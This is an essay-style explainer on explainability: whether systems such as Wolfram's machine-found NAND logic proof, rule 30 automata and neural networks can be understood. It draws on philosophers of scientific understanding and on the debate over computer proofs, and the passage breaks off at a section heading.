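# Explainability as human understanding: can computational systems we can observe but not comprehend be made intelligible?

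## Seeing what a system does without understanding it

Explainability is the degree to which people can understand why a computational system gives the results it does. A computational system is anything that turns inputs or starting states into results by following definite rules, such as a payroll program or the neural network behind a chatbot. Researchers call a system opaque when a person cannot understand how it works. Sometimes this is because the owner keeps the rules secret. But even when people can inspect every rule and intermediate step, they may be unable to say why the system produces a particular result.

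In *Logic, Explainability and the Future of Understanding* (2018), Stephen Wolfram, who has spent decades experimenting with very simple programs, writes: "Yes, we can see what happens. But can we understand it?" He holds that a thing is explainable if humans can understand it. In his view, people who have recorded every step a system takes, or repeated the steps by hand, do not yet understand it. They begin to understand it when they can reason about why it behaves as it does. He applies his question to three very different systems.

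### A proof, an automaton and an image classifier

In January 2000 Wolfram's computer search found one short axiom that looked like enough to generate all of ordinary logic, and a theorem-proving program then found a proof that it is. Anyone can check the proof step by step, but it gives no hint of why the result is true, because the intermediate results don't connect to anything a mathematician would recognise.

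The second system is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each have one of a few colours, with a fixed rule that repeatedly recolours all of them at once. A cell's new colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. With two colours there are eight possible combinations, so the rule can be written as a list of eight entries. In Wolfram's favourite, rule 30, a cell whose left neighbour is white turns black only if it or its right neighbour is black. A cell whose left neighbour is black turns black only if it and its right neighbour are both white. If the first row has a single black cell and the rest are white, the next four rows are 111, 11001, 1101111 and 110010001, where 1 is black and 0 is white. A child could work out more rows, yet the pattern they form is extremely complicated, which surprised Wolfram when he first saw such patterns in the 1980s.

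For the 2018 essay, Wolfram ran a three-colour automaton from a random row of 3,000 cells for 1,500 steps. We can see all of the roughly 4.5 million cells this produced and trace each one's colour to the three cells above it. But to find out whether the pattern will eventually die out, Wolfram says, we may have to keep running the automaton, with no general limit on how long that takes.

Wolfram's last example is a neural network that labels pictures with words such as "boat" or "giraffe". One can record every number the network computes. He likens the process to a game of Twenty Questions, in which a series of distinctions narrows down the answer. A person can recognise some of these distinctions, such as whether the picture contains a lot of blue, but he writes, without giving a count, that most of them are features of the world that humans do not notice and have no words for.

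People lack something slightly different in each case: a reason why the proof's result holds, a forecast of what the automaton will do, and words for what the classifier detects. Wolfram treats the proof and the classifier as closely related, because in both an automated process has produced waypoints that people do not recognise, and people might in time learn to recognise some of them. New words seem less likely to help people predict what the automaton will eventually do.

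### Where a network's weights come from

A neural network is a layered calculation. The input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture. Each unit in the first layer multiplies each number by a separate weight, adds up the products and an offset, and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. (Other simple functions can replace this last step.) The next layer does the same with the first layer's results, and so on until the final layer gives an answer, such as a score for each label. In symbols, one layer turns a list x into max(0, Wx + b), where W is a table of weights and b is a list of offsets. People usually count the offsets among the weights, since both are adjustable.

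A very small network shows that nothing in this recipe is mysterious as such. Let there be two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, and suppose the output should be 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Two units are enough:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- output = h₁ − 2h₂

Inputs of 1 and 0 give h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0, so the output is 1. Inputs of 1 and 1 give h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 1, so the output is 0. A reader can see directly from the weights that h₁ counts the ones and that h₂ rises above zero only when there are two, in which case it cancels the count. Large networks therefore cannot be opaque merely because they consist of weighted sums.

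Image classifiers have millions of weights, and large language models have billions. Nobody writes these by hand, partly because there are so many and partly because nobody can state, in terms of pixel brightness, what makes a picture a picture of a giraffe. Engineers instead write a training procedure to find the weights. The procedure starts with random weights and runs the network on a batch of examples. It measures how far the outputs are from the right answers as a single number, called the loss, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would lower it. A weight w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η is a small step size. The procedure then repeats these steps with the next batch. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text, and the right answer is the next word or piece of a word.

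So engineers may know every line of the training procedure and very little about the network it produces. Arbesman, who argued a decade ago in his book *Overcomplicated* that people were already building technologies they did not fully understand, collects AI companies' descriptions of this problem. OpenAI calls AI "grown more than designed". Anthropic compares language models with living organisms, whose intricate mechanisms arose from the fairly simple principles of evolution. These are developers' characterisations rather than measurements, but they fit how training works. It selects weights for low loss, and no term in the loss rewards weights that a person could follow.

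### What publishing the weights removes

The developer of an open-weight language model publishes all of the model's weights online, along with the code that runs it. Anyone who downloads the model can feed it any text, stop the calculation at any layer and print out any number. It is hard to imagine a system that is easier to observe. Whether this makes the model less opaque depends on the kind of opacity one means, and philosophers and social scientists have distinguished several.

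*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) lists three sources of opacity that the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished in 2016: corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity. A system can have one of these without another. COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, is closed to outsiders because it is proprietary, but Doboszewski and Elder note that its documentation suggests it is not too complex to understand. The reverse is true of an open-weight language model, which is complex but has public weights, though not necessarily public training texts. Most of the public also lacks the technical knowledge to understand such a model, and a course in linear algebra would help with that more than further access to the weights.

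The problem of scale remains. To produce one piece of a word, a fairly small model with ten billion weights, all of them used in the calculation, performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight, or about twenty billion operations. A person doing one operation per second without sleeping would need more than six hundred years. Burrell also attributed the problem to a mismatch between the way machine learning works, by adjusting a great many quantities at once, and the way people reason about meanings, on a human scale.

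People debating how to hold algorithms to account often overlook the gap between seeing a system and understanding it. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford observe that writers on the subject sometimes equate seeing a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it. They ask whether opening a black box would ever be enough. An open-weight model is a fair test case because it is about as open as a system can be.

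### Steps that no person could know

Paul Humphreys introduced epistemic opacity into philosophy through his work on computer simulations. In 2004 he called a simulation opaque when "most steps in the process are not open to direct inspection and verification". By 2009 he had a more exact definition. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning those that bear on whether one may trust the process or draw conclusions from it. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) quotes a stronger version from Humphreys, in which the person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all the relevant elements.

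The open-weight model clearly fits the weaker definition. Nobody knows everything relevant about how it gets from a question to an answer, and somebody might know more next year. Whether it fits the stronger definition depends on what counts as "relevant", which the definition leaves unclear. If every multiplication is relevant, the six-hundred-year calculation shows that the model is opaque in the strong sense. But by that measure so is a program that adds up ten billion numbers, and nobody finds such a program hard to understand. If the relevant elements are instead a smaller set of larger mechanisms formed out of those multiplications, whether a human being could know them is an open question. The answer depends on whether such mechanisms exist and how many there are, which no definition of opacity can decide.

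Humphreys suggested that slowing a computation down until a person could examine each step would, in principle, make the process transparent. The philosopher Kathleen Creel gives two replies in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*. First, the examination could take longer than a lifetime, so a process that is transparent in principle could remain opaque in practice. Second, even a person who completed the examination might be unable to say how the steps work together to produce the result, or how much each contributes. The second reply is the more damaging because it applies even to someone with unlimited time. It also supports Wolfram's separation of seeing from understanding without relying on his claims about automata.

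### Algorithm, code and run

Creel's own proposal is to stop asking whether a system is transparent and to ask which of its levels is. She distinguishes three, and a person can have knowledge of one without the others:

- Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the system turns an input into an output.
- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm.
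- Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one particular occasion, on particular hardware and with particular data.

Her examples come from the sciences. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey implemented the same cosmological model in two standard software packages, compared the results, and found coding errors that the field had not noticed. They knew the algorithm, but the code implemented it incorrectly. On balloon-borne telescopes, cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics and corrupt the data. Studying the algorithm and the code would not reveal this fault, because it occurs only when the program runs.

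Publishing a model's weights helps users most at the level of the run. Users who run the model on their own machine can fix the input and settings, log every intermediate value and repeat the calculation, which customers who reach a model only through a company's website cannot do. The code is also fairly easy to follow, since most of it tells the machine to multiply tables of numbers, layer after layer. But Creel points out that a map of a program's parts helps little when the parts are tiny, simple and very numerous, as they are in a deep network.

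Publication does not provide functional transparency. Creel illustrates this with an image classifier. Someone who has the weights and a new picture could trace the response of each of thousands of neurons and so predict the network's label, but would still not know why the network got the picture right or why another network classifies differently. The same is true of a language model. We have the arithmetic that leads from a question about French history to the answer, but we don't know what rules, if any deserve the name, make that arithmetic produce the answer.

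Creel adds that a learning system contains at least two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that results from it. Engineers wrote the first and generally know it well. Florian Boge draws a related distinction for deep networks, which Doboszewski and Elder describe as one between opacity about how a network learns and opacity about what it learns. Releasing the weights does little to show how a network learned. Retracing the learning would also require the training texts, their order and the settings of the training procedure. Someone with all of that and enough computers could replay the whole of training, but would then have another very long record to make sense of.

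Not knowing what a network has learned can have practical consequences. Ratti's chapter gives the example of a network that sorts medical images into cancer and not cancer with high accuracy, but may do so by relying on non-medical information accidentally left in the images. The weights determine whether it does, but even if all of them are public, none is labelled "tumour" or "stray mark". Ratti reports that Humphreys later called this representational opacity. The machine constructs the details of its internal representations itself, spreads them over many units, and leaves them implicit, so people have to infer what the representations refer to or find out through some further transformation.

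### A lack of tools or a permanent limit

Opinions differ about this work of inference. Perhaps people merely lack the instruments and concepts for it, as biologists once did with cells. Anthropic's comparison with organisms suggests this view, and Arbesman, who had recommended methods borrowed from biology ten years earlier, is pleased to see the company use them. OpenAI is more pessimistic, saying that researchers can learn about small mechanisms within a network but cannot describe its overall behavior in a way they fully understand.

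Wolfram argues that part of this limit on understanding is permanent. To get the full benefit of computation, he says, people will have to deal with systems whose computational abilities equal those of their own brains. The outcomes of many such systems cannot be found in substantially fewer steps than the systems themselves take. He calls this computational irreducibility, and infers from it that people will never systematically understand those systems. But he allows that the particular features people choose to care about may have a perfectly good explanation at a higher level. This exception makes his position less bleak but harder to test, because he does not say in advance which features can be explained.

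Greif notes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that some writers treat opacity as a property of AI systems and others as a feature of the situation people are in. If it is a feature of the situation, better tools or new ideas can change it without any alteration to the system, whereas a property of the system would remain however much people learned. The open-weight model is no longer secret and its runs are on record, but it is unclear how much of its remaining opacity is of each kind.

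## What it takes for a person to understand something

To judge how much of a system's opacity is permanent, we first need to say what a person who understood the system would be able to do. Wolfram addresses this in the 2018 essay, under the heading "The Nature of Explainability". He writes that to call something explainable is to claim that humans can understand it, which requires that we can "wrap our brains around it". A person who understands a cellular automaton can "readily" reason about its behaviour "at some high level" or, as he also puts it, tell a story about it that other people find easy to follow. Working through the automaton by hand is not enough for this kind of understanding.

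So for Wolfram, understanding something requires a mental grasp of it, the ability to reason ahead to what it will do, and an account of it that one can pass on. He treats the last two as one ability, but a person may predict a system well without having any account to give, or may give a clear account that is wrong. Philosophers of science have studied these abilities for decades, mostly with physics in mind. Their views are more exact than Wolfram's, and several conflict with his.

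### Following every step

The complaint that following steps is not enough for understanding is older than computers. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, quotes Henri Poincaré, who asked whether a person understands a proof once they have checked that each inference is correct. Poincaré thought that most people also want to know why the inferences come in this order and no other, and that they do not think they have understood the proof until they see a purpose in that order.

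Strevens (2013), in *No Understanding without Explanation*, gives a general account of understanding that he calls the simple view. On this view, a person understands why something is the case if and only if they grasp a correct explanation of it. He takes an explanation to be a structured set of propositions, such as a deductive argument that ends in the fact to be explained. Grasping it means grasping both that the propositions are true and how they fit together, which takes more than knowledge. Suppose Newton's theory of gravity is true, and a reliable teacher tells a student its laws and that Kepler's laws of planetary motion follow from them. The student now knows the premises and that the conclusion follows, but Strevens says she does not understand Kepler's laws if she cannot see how they follow. He declines to say what grasping consists in, calling that perhaps the deepest question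 in philosophy, so his account gives no test for it.

Wolfram's hand calculation is a hard case for the simple view. Suppose a person runs rule 30 by hand from a single black cell for a thousand steps. The pattern can spread by one cell on each side at every step, so row t has 2t + 1 cells to fill in, or about a million in total. At one cell a second and eight hours a day, this takes seven working weeks. If asked why a certain cell in the last row is black, the person can validly deduce its color from the rule and the starting row, using a million intermediate results they worked out themselves. Carl Hempel, whose theory of explanation Strevens discusses, held that to explain an event is to deduce it from true premises that include a law. If the automaton's rule counts as a law, the person has an explanation and has worked through every step of the deduction.

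Strevens has two ways to avoid concluding that this person understands. First, grasping an explanation includes seeing how all its parts bear on one another, and nobody can hold a million steps in view, so the person at the desk has every fact about the run but no overview of it. Second, unlike Hempel, Strevens explains an outcome by the factors that made a difference to it, and he counts a more abstract model as deeper, other things being equal. A complete record of the run mixes what mattered with what didn't.

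Machine-learning researchers met the same problem when they tried to define interpretability. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton listed several possible meanings of the word, including simulatability. A model is simulatable if a person can contemplate all of it at once. In practice, this means the person can take the input and the weights and work through every calculation to the prediction in a reasonable time. Lipton admitted that "reasonable" is vague, but people's capacities are limited enough that a linear model with thousands of terms fails the test, as does an unwieldy decision tree. A compact neural network might do better than either.

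The time limit excludes the seven-week calculation, but simulatability still amounts to replaying the system, only faster. A bank clerk who applies a decision tree of five questions to loan applications can work out any verdict in a minute. She may not know why these five questions separate people who repay from people who don't, or which applicants the tree is likely to misclassify. If so, the tree is simulatable for her, but she does not understand it in Wolfram's sense. Nor does understanding always require simulatability. Nobody could step through the earlier program that adds up ten billion numbers, but people understand it. Lipton offered simulatability as one of several kinds of transparency, another being whether each part of a model has a meaning that a person can state.

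### Reasoning ahead without running the system

According to Henk de Regt's *Scientific understanding* (2015), understanding a phenomenon is the ability to use a theory to predict how the phenomenon behaves. The theory has to be intelligible to the people using it. His later book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, gives a test for intelligibility, which is quoted in a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. A theory T is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can "recognize the qualitatively characteristic consequences of T without performing exact calculations". Passing the test is sufficient for a theory to be intelligible, but de Regt leaves room for other ways it can be.

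Rule 30 allows a small demonstration. The white cell just outside the left edge of the pattern has white on its left and black on its right, so it turns black and becomes the new edge. The old edge cell has white on its left and is itself black, so it stays black. From the second step on, the cell to the right of the old edge is also black, and since it has black on its left, it turns white. Every row from then on therefore begins black, black, white. Anyone who has followed this knows how row one million begins without working out the rows before it. The person who coloured a million cells may never have noticed. (The argument settles three cells of a row that has two million and one.)

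Predicting correctly is still not enough for understanding, as a lookup table shows. Suppose someone has a table of the products of all pairs of whole numbers from 1 to 999, which has 998,001 entries. They can answer every question in that range instantly and correctly, but the table has no entry for 1,000 times 7. A child who knows that multiplication is repeated addition can work that out. We can detect the table owner's lack of understanding by asking a question outside the table, but a table could in principle be complete. A classifier of black-and-white pictures 28 pixels square has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible inputs, or about 10²³⁶. Nobody could write down a table of all its outputs, but someone who had one could predict the output for every picture and still be unable to say why the classifier produces any of them.

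In *Understanding Why* (2015), Alison Hills argues that understanding why something is so means having a set of abilities to work with reasons. A person with these abilities can follow someone else's explanation, give one in their own words, and draw the right conclusion when the reasons change a little. On this account, the owner of the complete table lacks this understanding because the table lists results without reasons, so the owner can't work out what would follow if the reasons changed.

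Wilkenfeld's *Understanding as Compression* instead faults the table for storing too much. On his account, one person understands something better than another in a given context to the extent that they can generate more of the information useful in that context from a shorter accurate representation. He adapts a measure from statistics called minimum description length. Given some data D, one looks for the hypothesis H that minimizes L(H) + L(D|H), where L(H) is the length of the hypothesis and L(D|H) is the length of the description the data still needs once the hypothesis is known. If a million digits alternate between 0 and 1, the hypothesis "they alternate, starting with 0" describes everything except how many digits there are, but if the digits are random, no hypothesis makes the total description shorter.

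Wilkenfeld illustrates the idea with a fellow student who, to move fast in an exam, memorised an entire proof that a certain system of logic is sound, meaning that it never leads from truths to a falsehood. The system had a single connective, the NAND operation from which Wolfram built his axiom. If the student had forgotten one trivial step in the middle, he would have been lost. An experienced logician remembers the main idea and the rules of the system, and works out the rest of the proof from them.

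Wolfram agrees that compression matters, and describes naming recurring structures as "a kind of information compression". He shows that the enormous formula for solving the general fourth-degree equation becomes much shorter once its repeated parts have names. But his machine-found proof already has its repeated parts set out as lemmas, and people still cannot read it. Wilkenfeld accepts that not every compression helps. A computer may store a proof efficiently as patterns of symbols, but a person could hardly rebuild the proof from them.

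Rule 30 is a harder case for Wilkenfeld. Eight entries, a starting row and the number 1,000 exactly describe the whole pattern of a million cells, and few things compress so well. If only description length mattered, anyone who had learned the eight entries and could apply them would understand the pattern almost perfectly, which Wolfram denies. Wilkenfeld compares how much a person must store with how much they can get out of it, but he doesn't count the work of getting it out. He does say that someone who merely knows which button launches a predicting program does not understand much, because the program does the cognitive work. That reply is less convincing when someone patiently calculates the pattern by hand, because they do all the work themselves. De Regt's clause about exact calculation solves this problem. If a person must be able to unpack the short representation by reasoning,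 without running the whole system, then the hand calculation no longer counts as understanding, but the argument about the left edge still does. Wolfram seems to require much the same thing when he uses the word "readily".

### Whether the explanation has to be true

Wolfram requires a story that other people could readily understand. In that passage he does not say that the story must also be true, perhaps because he takes this for granted, but one of his own products shows why it needs saying. Wolfram|Alpha, a website that answers mathematical questions, finds integrals by systematic methods that no student would use. When a student asks to see the steps, the program works out a separate solution using classroom tricks. Wolfram says that it would not be useful to show how the program actually got the result. The displayed steps are correct and explain why the answer is right, but not how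 the program found it. This hardly matters for homework, but someone refused a loan by a neural network is worse off if the bank gives sensible reasons that played no part in the refusal.

Strevens insists on truth. Young-earth creationists believe that a great flood formed the Grand Canyon in about a year. Suppose that their account is well constructed and that they follow every part of it. They still do not understand how the canyon formed, he says, because the account is false, however strong their sense of understanding may be. He separates this from understanding a theory, which means being able to use it to explain things as it would explain them if it were true. A historian may thus understand phlogiston theory, the abandoned idea that burning things release a special substance, while the chemists who believed it did not understand combustion. (Deliberate simplifications need not count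 as false in this sense. Strevens reads them as true claims about what makes no difference.)

De Regt says that the crucial condition for understanding is intelligibility, not truth. An explanation must also be consistent and fit the observations, but he treats these as values that scientists may rank and apply differently from case to case. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that a just-so story, made up to fit the facts, could meet all these conditions. Wilkenfeld takes a middle position, keeping the word "accurate" in his definition but saying he could drop it if someone convinced him that false beliefs can yield understanding.

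The two-unit network described earlier adds its two inputs and, once the total goes above 1, subtracts twice the excess, so it outputs 1 when one input is 1 and the other is 0. Someone who has not seen the weights might suppose that the network subtracts one input from the other and drops any minus sign. This explanation is simple and consistent, and it gives the right output for all four combinations of 0 and 1. But for inputs of ½ and ½ it predicts 0, while the network's units give h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0, so the output is 1.

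De Regt could fairly reply that the story was adequate for inputs of 0 and 1. But one of the main reasons to understand a network is to predict what it will do with inputs nobody has tried, and a story that fits past results may still get those wrong. Strevens therefore has the stronger argument about computational systems. Researchers who study neural networks call an explanation faithful if it describes how the system actually reached its result, and Wolfram's standard should require faithfulness too.

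### Understanding without words

Wolfram's demand for a story faces an objection from the philosopher Peter Lipton. Someone who plays with an orrery, a mechanical model of the planets, may come to understand why planets sometimes seem to move backwards across the sky, yet be able to show this only with the orrery and not in words. Lipton concluded that understanding is possible without explanation, since an explanation must be something one can make explicit. Strevens answers that this person does grasp an explanation and is merely "the wrong person for the job" of stating it. Khalifa, in *The Role of Explanation in Understanding*, accepts that there are other ways to understand, but holds that people should judge them by how well they replicate what a good and correct explanation would provide. All three allow that a person can understand something without being able to tell a story about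 it.

A technician who has worked with an image classifier for years might be able to tell at a glance which pictures it will mislabel, and be right 99 times out of 100, without knowing how she does it. She can reason ahead, or at least reach the right conclusions, but she lacks the ability to give an explanation in her own words, which is one of those Hills lists.

Judging by his treatment of another of Lipton's examples, Strevens's view of her would depend on what lies behind the intuition. Galileo argued that heavy things cannot fall faster than light ones. If they did, a light stone tied to a heavy one should slow it down, but the pair should also fall faster than the heavy stone alone, because together they are heavier. Lipton thought that this argument lets people understand why the rate of falling does not depend on mass, even if they have never heard the scientific explanation. Strevens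 points out that the argument relies on an unspoken intuition that a rope makes no difference to how things fall. He says that listeners understand only if the intuitions that persuade them are part of the correct explanation.

The technician may be responding to the same details of a picture that mislead the classifier, in which case she understands something about how it fails, even if she can't put it into words. Or she may have learned, without realising it, that the pictures it mislabels mostly come from one camera, in which case she can predict the failures without understanding them. Her record of success would look the same in both cases, so somebody would have to alter the pictures and see whether her judgement and the classifier's label change together.

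This suggests that Wolfram's story is a reasonable condition for calling a system explainable, but a doubtful one for saying that a person understands it. The technician may well understand the classifier without such a story. But calling a system explainable is a claim about people in general, and whatever she knows is lost to everyone else when she retires.

### By whom, about what, and for what purpose

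Suppose researchers produce a correct explanation of some network that only ten specialists in the world can follow. Humans can understand the network, in the sense that ten of them do. This fits the view in de Regt and Dieks's *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (2003) that whether a theory is intelligible depends on the context and can change over time. De Regt's book treats scientists' skills as the decisive part of that context. Everyone else is in the position of Strevens's student. They can learn from a reliable source that the explanation exists and is correct, and may have good reason to trust the ten, but they do not understand the network themselves. Wolfram came close to naming an audience when he considered offering a prize for making his logic proof explainable. He suggested that a winning entry might be a one-hour video explaining the proof to a typical mathematician,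 though he thought this criterion "rather subjective".

Wilkenfeld includes context in his definition of understanding. Someone with a doctorate in philosophy understands first-order logic by the standards of a university course. But if that person were competing for a job with a resurrected Alfred Tarski, the great twentieth-century logician, people might reasonably say that only Tarski really understands logic. What the question is about also matters. Wilkenfeld notes that storing patterns of colour is usually a poor way to understand a painting, but it may suit an artist who wants to know why the painting provokes a visceral reaction. People may likewise want to know different things about a classifier of medical scans. A hospital may want to know whether it will work with a new scanner, a patient why it flagged their scan, and an engineer which parts could be removed without loss. An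 explanation that satisfies one of them may be useless to the others.

Understanding also comes in degrees. Wilkenfeld's six-year-old daughter understands why he is late home when he tells her that a meeting ran long. His wife, who has sat through such meetings, understands it better because she can work out what probably held things up and what mood he will be in. Neither Wilkenfeld nor Strevens says where on this scale understanding begins. The claim that "humans can understand it" therefore needs a threshold, and Wolfram does not supply one.

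Whether a model is explainable depends on who is trying to understand it, but for any given person it is a matter of fact, just as it is a fact whether a particular person can reach a shelf. We can test, for example, whether a particular doctor can use an explanation to work out how a classifier will treat scans from a new machine. The statement that a model is explainable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who can understand the model, what they understand about it, and what they can do as a result. Without those details, a company could call any model explainable by choosing a very easy question, such as whether the model works by multiplying tables of numbers.

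Showing that something is unexplainable is much harder. If the ten specialists fail, or if nobody succeeds this year, that shows only that those who tried could not explain it with what they now know. A permanent limit would have to hold for every person, however well taught, so an argument for one cannot depend on people's current words and theories. Wolfram's argument from computational irreducibility is at least the right kind, because no amount of education can reduce the number of steps a computation needs.

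## A correct proof that nobody understands

Wolfram's logic proof is a good place to look for such a limit because nothing about it is secret or in doubt. Yet in January 2025, twenty-five years after his computer found the first version, Wolfram reported in *Who Can Understand the Proof?* that nobody, himself included, had made much progress in understanding it.

### How a search found the axiom

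The proof concerns NAND, an operation on two statements. Wolfram writes it as a dot: p·q is true unless p and q are both true. NAND alone can express the rest of logic. For example, "not p" is p·p, and "p or q" is (p·p)·(q·q). In 1913 Henry Sheffer gave three axioms for NAND from which all the laws of logic follow:

- (p·p)·(p·p) = p
- p·(q·(q·q)) = p·p
- (p·(q·r))·(p·(q·r)) = ((q·q)·p)·((r·r)·p)

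Carew Meredith, a mathematics coach in Cambridge and later in Ireland, worked on shortening such lists for nearly twenty years and by 1967 had a very compact pair of axioms. Wolfram, who did not know of this work, decided to list all possible single axioms in order of size and test each one.

An axiom sets a condition that the dot must meet but does not define the dot, so one can write out every possible table of values for the dot and see which tables meet the condition. Wolfram gives the example ((p·p)·q)·(q·p) = q. If p and q can only be true or false, the only tables that work are NAND and its close relative NOR. A table with three values also works, but no three-valued table satisfies all the laws of logic. Whatever follows from an axiom holds in every table that satisfies the axiom, so at least one law of logic does not follow from this axiom.

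By five in the morning on Saturday, January 29, 2000, Wolfram had ruled out every axiom with four dots or fewer. Fourteen candidates with five dots survived until that evening, when they all failed. There were 288,684 candidates with six dots. His program reduced these to 25, and over the next few days he eliminated all but two. A theorem-proving program then showed that each of the two is enough for all of logic. One of them is

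((p·q)·r)·(p·((p·r)·p)) = r

We can easily check that NAND satisfies this equation. Suppose p is false. Then p·q is true, so the first half, (p·q)·r, equals "not r". The second half is true, because it begins with p, and NAND gives "true" whenever either side is false. Combining "not r" with "true" gives r. Now suppose p is true. Then the second half equals "not r", and the first half is either "true" or "not r", depending on q. Combining either one with "not r" gives r.

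That argument takes a minute and explains why the axiom is true of logic. The theorem is much stronger, because it means that every other law of logic follows from this one equation. One of those laws is p·q = q·p. Anyone who knows that the dot means NAND can see that the order makes no difference, but a proof from the axiom has to turn p·q into q·p using only the equation.

### One step by hand

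Each step of the proof combines two equations that the program already has and produces a new one. Sheffer's first two axioms show how this works. Read from right to left, the second axiom allows us to replace anything of the form x·x with x·(q·(q·q)). The left side of the first axiom, (p·p)·(p·p), has this form, with p·p in the place of x. Making the replacement gives

(p·p)·(q·(q·q)) = p

and the step is finished. A patient child could check it.

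Other steps also require us to choose what the letters stand for in the equation we are changing. Take the part (p·q)·r of Wolfram's axiom, and let p be a·b, let q be c, and let r be a·((a·c)·a). This part then reads ((a·b)·c)·(a·((a·c)·a)), which is the left side of the axiom itself, written with a, b and c. It therefore equals c. Making the same choices in the rest of the axiom gives

c·((a·b)·(((a·b)·(a·((a·c)·a)))·(a·b))) = a·((a·c)·a)

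This takes a few minutes with a pencil. The actual proof also begins by applying the axiom to itself, and Wolfram admits that even this first step is hard to follow. A reader can confirm that the new equation is correct without having any idea what it is for.

### What the proof looks like from above

A current version of Wolfram's software produces a 307-step proof that fills about thirty pages. The intermediate results, or lemmas, contain up to 60 symbols, although the axioms at the end are short. The program takes 104 steps to prove p·q = q·p, and these include much of the hard work, so Wolfram mostly studied that part.

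The program derives far more lemmas than it uses. Applying the axiom to itself in the second way gives 24 new lemmas, of which four appear in the proof. The next level gives 31,431, of which 13 appear. By the late stages of the search, the program held just over a million candidate lemmas. A reader can therefore check that each step is allowed but cannot see why the program took it over thousands of others. Poincaré thought people want that kind of reason.

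Wolfram also measured how much the lemmas shorten the proof. Replacing each lemma with its own derivation until only the axiom is left turns the 104 steps into 83,314 applications of the axiom, about 800 times as many. Near the middle of this expanded proof, one expression reaches a size of 63,245.

### The challenge of 2025

To mark the anniversary, Wolfram publicly challenged readers to understand the proof. He meant roughly that a human should be able to follow and reproduce it, and with luck have an "aha!" moment. He sees little sense in naming chunks of the proof and memorising them, as medieval students did with forms of argument such as Barbara and Celarent, unless the chunks connect with ideas that are useful elsewhere. Otherwise someone could give the whole proof a single name and claim it was short.

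Wolfram tried naming the combinations of NANDs that occur most often, but this did not make the proof much shorter or clearer. He then looked for lemmas that might serve as landmarks by having his program prove 1,341 small theorems about NAND. The proofs used about 200,000 lemmas, of which only about 1,200 were different, and 49 occurred in every proof. These shared lemmas make poor landmarks because some are very long, and they come at the start of each proof and have no uniform connection with what follows. When he allowed the program to assume all 49, the proof of p·q = q·p shrank to 51 lemmas but was no easier to understand.

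One of Wolfram's smaller results suggests that length is only part of the problem. A proof of another theorem took 56 steps from the axiom, 18 with p·q = q·p added as an assumption, and nine with one more lemma. A person can keep nine steps in view, but he still found them remarkably hard to follow.

Perhaps the program simply finds poor proofs. Wolfram tested it on 5,062 lemmas he knew could be proved in two steps. It most often took four, and for one lemma it took 15. So there may well be a shorter proof of the main theorem, although other theorem provers found similar proofs, usually a little longer.

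He also asked language models for help. When he requested a proof from scratch, a typical answer assumed that the dot is associative, so that (a·b)·c equals a·(b·c), which is false for NAND. When he supplied the finished proof and asked for an explanation, he got an essay that described the problem well but failed on the details. When he asked whether the lemmas resembled any known mathematics, the models suggested several areas, but none quite fit. These trials are a poor guide to what language models can do now, because by late 2026 newer models were proving theorems that specialists had failed to prove.

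Wolfram doubts that anyone will make the proof understandable. He thinks it is probably a case of computational irreducibility, in which no shortcut exists, and that the theorem "just happens to be true". He compares it with some cellular automata that die out after exactly 100 steps, most of them for no reason he can give. This is a reasonable guess, but his experiments show only that several ways of shortening or renaming one proof did not help, and he concedes that a suitable abstraction might exist. Mathematicians have tended to find such abstractions eventually, sometimes after centuries. Wolfram replies that this record is biased, because mathematicians mostly stay interested in subjects where somebody found one.

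### Proofs too long to survey

Mathematicians had already argued about a computer proof in the 1970s. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a great deal of computing to prove the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. If some maps needed five colours, one of them would be the smallest. Appel and Haken drew up a list of arrangements of countries and showed that this smallest map would have to contain at least one of them. For each arrangement, a computer then checked that a map containing it could not be the smallest that needs five colours, so no map needs five. *Truth Without Comprehension* (Yu and Jia, 2025) puts the number of arrangements at 1,936 and reports that mathematicians at the time worried about undetected bugs and about whether a truth means much if nobody can see why it holds.

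In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the four-colour theorem changes what people mean by a proof. A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through all of it and be convinced by the argument. Nobody had done that with the four-colour proof. People believed the crucial part because of a computer's output, which they trusted for the kind of reasons they trust a laboratory instrument. Tymoczko concluded that the proof had brought experimental evidence into mathematics.

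One can reply that mathematicians who check long proofs by hand have always relied on memory and eyesight, and usually on theorems that other people have checked. According to Yu and Jia, the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry, fills about ten thousand journal pages. Few people could claim to have surveyed it alone.

Tymoczko's argument does not apply to Wolfram's proof, because a person can check the proof without trusting a computer. At ten steps an hour, a reader would get through all 307 steps in a working week. The reader could then be convinced by the argument itself but would still not understand it, because it has no plan that anyone can state. The proof of the four-colour theorem is longer, and nobody wants to read its case checks, but it is easier to understand. A student can learn in an afternoon why checking those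 cases is enough.

Some later computer proofs are far longer. In 2016, a computer proved that the whole numbers cannot be divided into two groups so that neither contains three numbers with a² + b² = c². It left a record of about 200 terabytes, which Yu and Jia say takes about two days to recheck on a computing cluster. A reader can understand what an exhaustive search is, but the record gives no reason beyond the search itself why every such division fails.

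### What a proof is for

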